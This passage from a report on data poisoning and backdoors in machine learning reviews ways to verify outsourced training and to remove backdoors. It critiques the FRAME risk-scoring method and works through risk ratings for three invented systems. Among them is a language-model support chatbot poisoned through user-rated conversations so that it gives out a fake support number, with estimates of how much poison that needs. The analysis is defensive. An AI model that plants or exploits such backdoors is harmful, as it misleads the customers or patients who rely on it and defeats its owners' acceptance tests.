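*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one example per step. At its slowest rate, proving a single pass over the spam filter's 10,000 messages would take about 29 days on one graphics processor, or about three months if the trainer also had to make new commitments at every step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines the proofs for all the steps into one file of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in a fifth of a second. Xia and colleagues say zkLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as an ordinary training step. Proofs are therefore conceivable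 for a small adapter, but not for pretraining a large language model.

A faster option is trusted hardware, a protected part of a chip that certifies which program it ran, but the client has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design. Another option is to have several providers run the same job and settle any disagreement by checking the disputed step. According to Xia and colleagues, this requires only one of the providers to be honest.

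A proof of correct training doesn't show that the data were clean. If an outsider poisoned the client's mail archive, an honest contractor will train a poisoned filter and can still prove that it followed instructions. Inspecting the data first may not help much. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned examples that had subtle changes and correct labels. The paper's own method compares each training image with a few that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. It found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in tests of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but someone must first find and confirm the reference images. The client should also supply the random numbers for the training, because a trainer can hide a backdoor in the starting weights.

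### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose a defense against backdoors that does not try to detect them. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose the correct answer is always 3a + 2b, where a and b are the two numbers in the input. For the input (10, 4), the answer should be 38, but the trainer has made the model answer 0. The client picks a random input, such as (6, 1), and asks about that and the remainder, (4, 3), instead of asking about (10, 4). The model answers 20 and 18, which add up to 38. The trainer can't sabotage these answers in advance without knowing which random numbers the client will pick, and a model that gave wrong answers to many ordinary inputs would fail the acceptance test.

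Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the middle value makes the result more reliable. If the model is wrong on 5% of random inputs, the sum of two answers is wrong at most about 10% of the time, and the middle value of 15 such sums is wrong only about once in 30,000 times.

This depends on an assumption about the true pattern in the data. Correcting single answers requires a pattern close to a linear function, as in the example, or to a polynomial, which can also include powers and products of the inputs. Producing a whole clean model requires a yes-or-no pattern with a particular mathematical structure, such as one that depends on only a few inputs or that a small decision tree can describe. The client has to justify this assumption from its knowledge of the problem. It also relies on the model's measured accuracy, but doesn't have to assume anything about how the trainer built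 the model.

The method can work even against undetectable backdoors, because the client treats every model the same way and gets essentially the same answers whether or not the model has a backdoor. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can work on a hosted service. Unlike the defence that adds noise to each input, it can query the model on inputs very different from the original, so a trainer can't defeat it by corrupting the outputs for all similar inputs.

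Nobody has shown that spam, photographs or ordinary language follow such simple patterns, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary. For language models, Matsuoka mentions specialised further training that made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger, but this method has no comparable guarantee.

### Which check suits which arrangement

The choice depends mainly on whether the client prescribes the training procedure and whether it receives the weights.

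| Check | Rented computers | Managed training service | Contractor with a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | Always worth doing | Always worth doing, but a host could serve a different model during the test | Always worth doing, with possible triggers added |
| Backdoor scan | Suitable | Usually only if the client receives the weights | Usually only if the client receives the weights |
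| Replicated training | Best fit, for classifiers | Only if the service follows set instructions and returns the weights after each part | Unsuitable if the contractor chooses the method |
| Training records | Suitable, since the client's own program can save them | Only if the service releases the saved weights and settings | Only if the contractor discloses its method and data |
| Trusted hardware | Suitable if the provider offers it | Suitable if the client can check which program ran | Only if the client can check the contractor's program |
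| Cryptographic proof of training | Possible for small adapter jobs | Best fit for small adapter jobs, since the weights can stay secret | Only if the contractor commits to a stated procedure |
| Removal without detection | Only for simple patterns | Only for simple patterns, but works without the weights | Only for simple patterns |

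## Combining the judgements into a risk rating

After working through these questions, an assessor has separate findings, such as a poison budget of 60 messages or a trigger that customers type every day. The owner usually wants a single rating, to compare poisoning with other risks. Assessors usually produce one by scoring each finding and putting the scores into a formula, which can introduce errors even if every finding is correct.

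### How FRAME calculates a score

Shapira and colleagues designed FRAME for owners who know their own system but not the research on attacks. The owner chooses one type of attacker and answers 33 questions. Eleven ask how much harm various attacks would do, 18 ask about conditions that make attacks easier or harder, and four describe the model and its use. Software does the rest. These questions matter most for poisoning:

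| Subject | What FRAME asks | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How easily can the attacker compromise it? | How many items the attacker can add, and how many the attack needs |
| Labels | How easily can the attacker cause wrong labels? | The share of labels that one person decides |
| Validation | How much cleaning and filtering does the owner do? | Whether it removes this particular kind of poison |
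| Retraining | How often, and from scratch or by fine-tuning? | Who supplied the starting model, and how long old data stay in use |
| Parameters | How secure are they against unauthorised changes? | Changes by somebody who has permission to make them |
| Trigger | How easily can the attacker manipulate inputs, digitally or physically? | Triggers that ordinary users supply |

The software turns each answer about conditions and harm into a number from 0 to 1. It then scores every attack on a fixed list:

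1. It multiplies the scores of all the conditions on which the attack depends. It does this once for a digital version of the attack and once for a physical one.
2. It takes the logarithm of each product and rescales the results, so that the easiest attack on the list gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.
3. It multiplies the rescaled feasibility by a success rate from published experiments. This gives a likelihood, L, for each version.
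4. It combines the two versions as 1 − (1 − L for digital) × (1 − L for physical).
5. It multiplies the result by an impact score and by 10.

Suppose the digital version has a rescaled feasibility of 0.7 and a success rate of 80%, so its likelihood is 0.56. The physical version has a likelihood of 0.1. Their combined likelihood is 1 − 0.44 × 0.9, or about 0.60. With an impact of 0.9, the attack scores 5.4 out of 10.

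The rescaling makes feasibility relative to the other attacks on the list. The hardest attack gets a feasibility of 0 even if it is quite possible, and the easiest gets 1 even if it is very difficult. A system with a score of 7 is therefore not necessarily more exposed than one with a score of 5. The scale also depends on a tiny number that the software adds before taking the logarithm, because zero has no logarithm. If feasibilities on the list range from 0 to 1, an attack with 0.26 is rescaled to 0.81 when the tiny number is 0.001, and to 0.90 when it is 0.000001.

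The success rates come from papers published in leading journals and conferences since 2010. If FRAME's dataset has no exact match for a system, the software accepts looser matches and gives them less weight. This will often happen with text, because 56% of the papers are about images. A language model extracted the records from the papers, and when the researchers checked 50 of them by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8.

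For poisoning, the more serious problem is that the records cover the type of model, the attacker's knowledge and the success rate, but not the amount of poison. FRAME never compares the amount an attacker could supply with the amount the attack needs. A success rate from an experiment with 10% poison can therefore end up in the rating of a system where an outsider could supply only 0.1%.

### A contractor falls between the entries

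None of the 33 questions covers who trains the model. The closest one is about unauthorised changes to the parameters. A hired trainer is authorised to set every weight, so an owner who has outsourced all the training can truthfully answer "very secure".

FRAME's list contains three entries for model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model itself. Unlike the backdoor entries, these don't depend on the attacker's ability to put a trigger into an input. That is appropriate when the trainer builds in behaviour that ordinary inputs set off, such as rejecting all mail from one company, but it overstates the risk when the trainer would have to submit the trigger personally.

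The list also links model poisoning only to the harm from a targeted attack, whereas NIST says that it can also produce the harm from a backdoor. No entry fits a backdoor planted by a hired trainer, the case that BadNets demonstrated, because the backdoor entries cover only attackers who must get poison into the owner's data, and the model-poisoning entries don't include a trigger.

The printed formula multiplies the feasibility of every attack by a trigger score, even attacks for which the list gives no trigger condition. If the software follows the formula literally, closing a system's inputs would reduce the score for model poisoning to zero, although the attack may not need those inputs.

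An owner can partly solve this by naming the contractor as the attacker, since FRAME allows any type of attacker. Access to the data and labels is then rated "very easy". But the trigger question is still about what the attacker can do to the inputs. If the contractor can't reach them, the answer is "not possible" and the backdoor entries drop to zero, even if the trigger is a name that the client's own staff type every day.

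### What multiplication does to the ranking

Multiplying the probabilities of independent conditions gives the probability that they all hold. If six such conditions each have a probability of 0.8, all six hold with a probability of 0.8⁶, or 0.26. FRAME, however, multiplies scores for answers such as "easy" and "hard", which aren't probabilities. An attack with six easy conditions, each scored 0.8, gets 0.26 and ranks below an attack with one hard condition scored 0.3. Taking the logarithm narrows the gap but doesn't change their order.

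Even with real probabilities, the conditions usually do affect one another. Somebody who can post product reviews for training can generally also post the review that carries the trigger. If six conditions with a probability of 0.8 always hold or fail together, the chance that they all hold is 0.8, three times what multiplication gives. Without knowing how the conditions are related, an assessor can only give limits:

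lower limit = sum of the chances − (number of conditions − 1), or 0 if this is negative

upper limit = the smallest single chance

For the six conditions, the limits are 0 and 0.8.

Multiplication also gives lower scores to attacks that the researchers described in more detail. The backdoor entries list about ten conditions each and the model-poisoning entries about five. If every condition scored 0.8, the backdoor would get 0.11 and model poisoning 0.33, and part of that difference would come from how finely the researchers had divided the conditions.

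Averaging the scores can give an attack a high rating even when a necessary condition is missing. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) rates 42 threats by averaging scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. A threat that scored 0 for exploitability and 4 on the other four scales would still average 3.2, more than many threats in the paper's table. The ratings also depend heavily on wording. "Decision AI Model Poisoning" gets 3.8 and "Machine learning tampering" gets 2.4, although their descriptions overlap. An attack that overloads a lidar sensor has the same five scores as machine-learning tampering, but its average is wrongly given as 2.5.

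FRAME's published impact formula contains an error too. It reads:

impact = (1 − severity of harm 1) × (1 − severity of harm 2) × …

According to the accompanying text, the impact rises with the number and severity of the harms, but the formula makes it fall. A single harm with a severity of 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1, while one with a severity of 0.2 gives 0.8. Subtracting the whole product from 1 would correct the formula. The published rankings generally put the harms that owners feared most near the top, so the software probably uses a correct version. Anybody who rebuilds the method from the paper should check the formula first.

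The treatment of defences is also doubtful. When an owner adds a defence, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by the attack success rate that remains, so a score of 6.0 becomes 1.8 if attacks still succeed 30% of the time. But the old score already included the success rate without the defence. If that rate was 60%, the defence has halved it and the new score should be 3.0.

### The six tests

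Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems. Developers or researchers who worked closely with each system filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed with the five highest-ranked attacks. Three experts on attacks on machine learning also rated the results.

| System | Attacker | Highest-ranked poisoning attack in the top five | Experts' accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
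| Scoring of product reviews | A buyer who posts reviews | None | 9/10 |
| Malware detection in email | An outsider who sends emails | None | 9/10 |
| Traffic control in a mobile network | Infected devices | Backdoor, first place, 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Ranking of product photos | A seller who uploads photos | General damage, third place, 4.7 | 8/10 |
| Control of satellite beams | Infected devices | General damage, second place, 6.4 | 10/10 |
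| Relevance of products to searches | A seller who writes descriptions | General damage, third place, 3.7 | 8/10 |

The favourable ratings are weak evidence because the experts saw FRAME's ranking before they gave their opinion, and they agreed on their answers as a group. It would have been a better test if they had ranked the attacks themselves before seeing FRAME's ranking. Also, nobody tried the attacks on the six systems to find out which ones worked.

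All six attackers were outsiders, and no model-poisoning entry reached a top five, so the tests don't show how FRAME handles a hired trainer. The top five for the email system is also surprising, because it consisted of attacks on the finished model and on private data. Shapira and colleagues remark that the system's retraining might take in emails from the attacker, which is how Nelson and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes.

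FRAME's scores are much less reliable than its questions, which are still useful as reminders and require an owner to look at labels, validation and retraining separately.

### Evidence levels and official checklists

Some assessments use qualitative measures instead of a formula. In *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed over 170 papers and introduced such measures for the exposure and severity of attacks on self-driving cars. They called for more realistic security evaluations and more research on attacks during training, so any rating of poisoning risk for these cars is based on limited evidence.

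A related paper offers a way to record how thin it is. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, whose co-authors include Grosse and Alahi, sort demonstrated weaknesses into four levels:

1. Researchers have shown the weakness in a type of model that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection.
2. They have shown it on a relevant task, such as reading traffic signs.
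3. They have shown it in a vehicle or on a similar testbed.
4. Somebody has reported it in a vehicle on the road.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues list six poisoning studies in a table, five at level 2 and one, on lane detection, at level 3 because the researchers used a small test vehicle. In 2024, they knew of no poisoning incident involving a vehicle. An assessor of any system could record such a level with each success rate, to avoid giving a figure from stored images the same weight as one from a working product. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also recommend checking every production model for backdoors with several different methods and giving an independent auditor full access to the model.

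NIST's taxonomy provides no scores, but it lists six kinds of control or access that an attacker might have:

- some of the training data
- the labels of that data
- the model's weights
- the source code, including third-party libraries and the random number generator
- the inputs during use
- the ability to send queries and see the answers

FRAME has no question about source code. According to NIST, an attacker who controls the code can plant a backdoor, particularly when a client outsources training. Questions about the code and the random numbers would also cover the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a model's starting weights. NIST adds that an attacker who can't set labels typically needs more poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. Secure labels therefore make the attack harder but don't rule it out.

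The main official guidance on training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other agencies. It covers risks from data suppliers, maliciously modified data and data that gradually stop resembling the real world. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, its main demands are that owners should check datasets against cryptographic hashes, track where data came from, keep them in signed databases that only allow additions, and require certifications from suppliers of data and models.

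An assessor needs to establish who supplied each dataset, who could have changed it since, and whether a record would reveal the change. These checks are good evidence of how much of the training data an outsider could poison, but they are little help in judging the risk that a contractor receives intact data and returns a poisoned model.

In the vehicle industry, regulators have started to consider suppliers as possible attackers. The EU's NIS Cooperation Group (2026), a body of national cybersecurity authorities, lists pressure on suppliers as one of the top risks for connected vehicles, because a government or military could force a supplier to build in something hidden and malicious. It makes sense to ask whether a model supplier could be pressured in the same way, even if it has no wish to harm its customers.

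### A rating that keeps the deciding condition visible

An assessor can avoid most of the problems with formulas by estimating chances for one attack at a time:

1. Pair each possible attacker with something that attacker might want. Include everyone who runs a stage of the training.
2. Cross out the conditions that this attacker doesn't need.
3. Estimate the chance that each remaining condition holds. For poisoned data, compare the number of items the attacker can supply with the number the attack needs.
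4. Calculate the upper and lower limits for all the conditions together.
5. Record the severity separately, along with the condition that has the smallest chance.

The result is the chance that an attack would work if somebody seriously tried it. FRAME's score is limited in the same way, because its questionnaire has no questions about motives. Whether anybody will try is a separate judgement, and usually a much less certain one.

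The three systems below are invented, as are all the numbers about them. The poison requirements come from the experiments described earlier.

| | Parts inspection | Support chatbot | Hospital triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorts photos of brake parts into sound and faulty | Answers customers' questions | Sorts emergency patients into urgent and less urgent |
| Who trains it | The factory | The company, which fine-tunes a language model every month | A contractor |
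| Training data | 60,000 photos from the factory's own cameras | 20,000 conversations, drawn at random from 400,000 that users rated as helpful | 80,000 of the hospital's past records |
| Models from outside | None, since training starts from random weights | A base model from its developer's official account | The finished model |
| Later training | None | None, and each month's version starts again from the base model | None |
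| Source of inputs | The factory's cameras | Anybody | The hospital's nurses |

### The parts inspector

An outsider can't add photos or labels, and no outside model enters the training. The poison budget is therefore zero, so outsiders can't poison the system and there is no need to consider triggers. An owner couldn't record this fully in FRAME, which offers "not possible" only for the trigger questions. Its strongest answer about access to training data is "very hard".

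Insiders need a separate estimate. Suppose the factory has 12 inspectors who each label 15,000 photos, and three of them, chosen at random, label each photo by majority vote. If two honest inspectors disagree on 1% of photos, a dishonest third can decide about 150 labels, or 0.25% of the dataset. The inspector can't choose these borderline photos, so they are unlikely to show the part or the mark that the attack requires, even though that number might be enough for an attack on a single image. A 5% chance that the inspector could supply enough suitable poison seems generous, and because it is the smallest of the chances, it is also the upper limit on the whole attack's chance of success.

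Two inspectors working together are more dangerous. About one photo in 22, or some 2,700 in total, would go to both of them, and they could decide the label of every one. The factory can't rule out this attack on the basis of its poison budget, so it has to ask whether the inspectors could also arrange for suitable parts to appear in those photos, and later on the production line.

The vote therefore keeps a single inspector's chance of poisoning the system low. If the factory had only one inspector label each photo to save money, each of the 12 inspectors would decide 5,000 labels, about 8% of the data, and could pick which ones to falsify. The risk rating for a dishonest inspector would rise from low to high.

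The factory could also reverse its rating for outsiders without changing the data. If it started from a downloaded model so that it needed fewer photos and less computing time, the rating would depend on the supplier and on who could put a trigger on a part.

### The support chatbot

The company's base model needs a separate assessment that treats the developer as the possible attacker. The more obvious risk comes from a user who wants customers to receive a fake support number when they ask about one product.

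Suppose this user runs 30 accounts, and each can contribute 100 conversations a month with a "helpful" rating. The company uses 5% of rated conversations:

30 × 100 × 0.05 = 150 poisoned conversations

That is above the range of 20 to 90 for simple backdoors in fine-tuning, but nobody has measured this exact behaviour, and some of the 150 conversations may be poor examples of it. A reasonable estimate is a 70% chance that the poison is sufficient. Suppose there is also a 90% chance that the company's tests before release miss the problem. The trigger is certain to occur, because customers mention the product every day. The limits are:

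lower limit = 0.7 + 0.9 + 1 − 2 = 0.6

upper limit = 0.7

If the chatbot has 40,000 conversations a day, 0.1% of them concern the product, and the backdoor works half the time, about 20 customers a day will get the fake number. The effect would last a month, after which the attacker would have to poison the next version.

The attacker's 150 examples are more than the 20–90 needed in this case, but the result differs for other aims. An attacker who wants the chatbot to make hidden calls to software tools would probably need about 1,000 examples, so 150 would be too few. General damage is also unlikely, since the poison makes up only 0.75% of the training data.

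A limit of five rated conversations per account would cut the attacker's budget to 7.5 poisoned conversations, below even the nine carefully selected examples that worked in one experiment. That would reverse the rating only if new accounts were hard to get, because an attacker with 80 accounts would be back at 20 poisoned conversations.

Training on a smaller sample of user data makes the attack harder. If the company trained on all 400,000 rated conversations to dilute the poison, the poisoned share would stay at 0.75%, but the number of poisoned conversations would rise to 3,000, which would be enough for the hidden tool calls as well. If it trained on only 2,000, the attacker would get about 15 into the set. The company would have to weigh this protection against the loss of useful examples.

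### The hospital's triage model

The poison budget is irrelevant for the hospital because the contractor trains the model. If the hospital considers only outsiders, it will reach the same low rating as the factory, because its records are closed and only nurses enter patient information.

Suppose an honestly trained model would classify 92% of patients correctly, and the hospital accepts any model that scores above 90% in a test on 3,000 past records. A hostile contractor makes the model rate every patient from one care home as less urgent. One patient in 500 comes from that home, so the test would include about six of them. Even six extra errors would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

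The model would almost certainly pass, with perhaps a 95% chance once the hospital's other checks are included. No later training could remove the behaviour, and nurses would supply the trigger whenever they entered the care home's name. If the contractor tries, both limits are therefore 95%. With 250 patients a day, the model would process a patient from the care home every other day, or about 180 times a year, and some of those patients would wait too long for treatment.

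CPO Magazine reports that the official guidance on data security recommends buying models only from providers that can formally certify the integrity of their data. Such a certificate wouldn't change the rating here, because the contractor could keep all 80,000 records intact and still train on altered copies, or change the weights after training.

The rating would change if the hospital took over the training. The hospital would inspect the contractor's code, then run it on its own computers with its own records and random numbers. The contractor could still hide something in the code, but could no longer choose the weights freely. If the contractor won't hand over the code but will disclose the procedure, the hospital could pay other providers to repeat parts of the training, since the model is a classifier.

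The hospital might also be able to reduce the harm of an attack without changing its feasibility. For example, a nurse could assess every patient first, and the model could be allowed only to raise the nurse's urgency rating. The hidden rule would then no longer push patients from the care home below that rating. A hostile contractor could still delay them by making the model raise the urgency of many others, but the hospital would be more likely to notice a sudden rise in urgent cases than a few misjudged patients.
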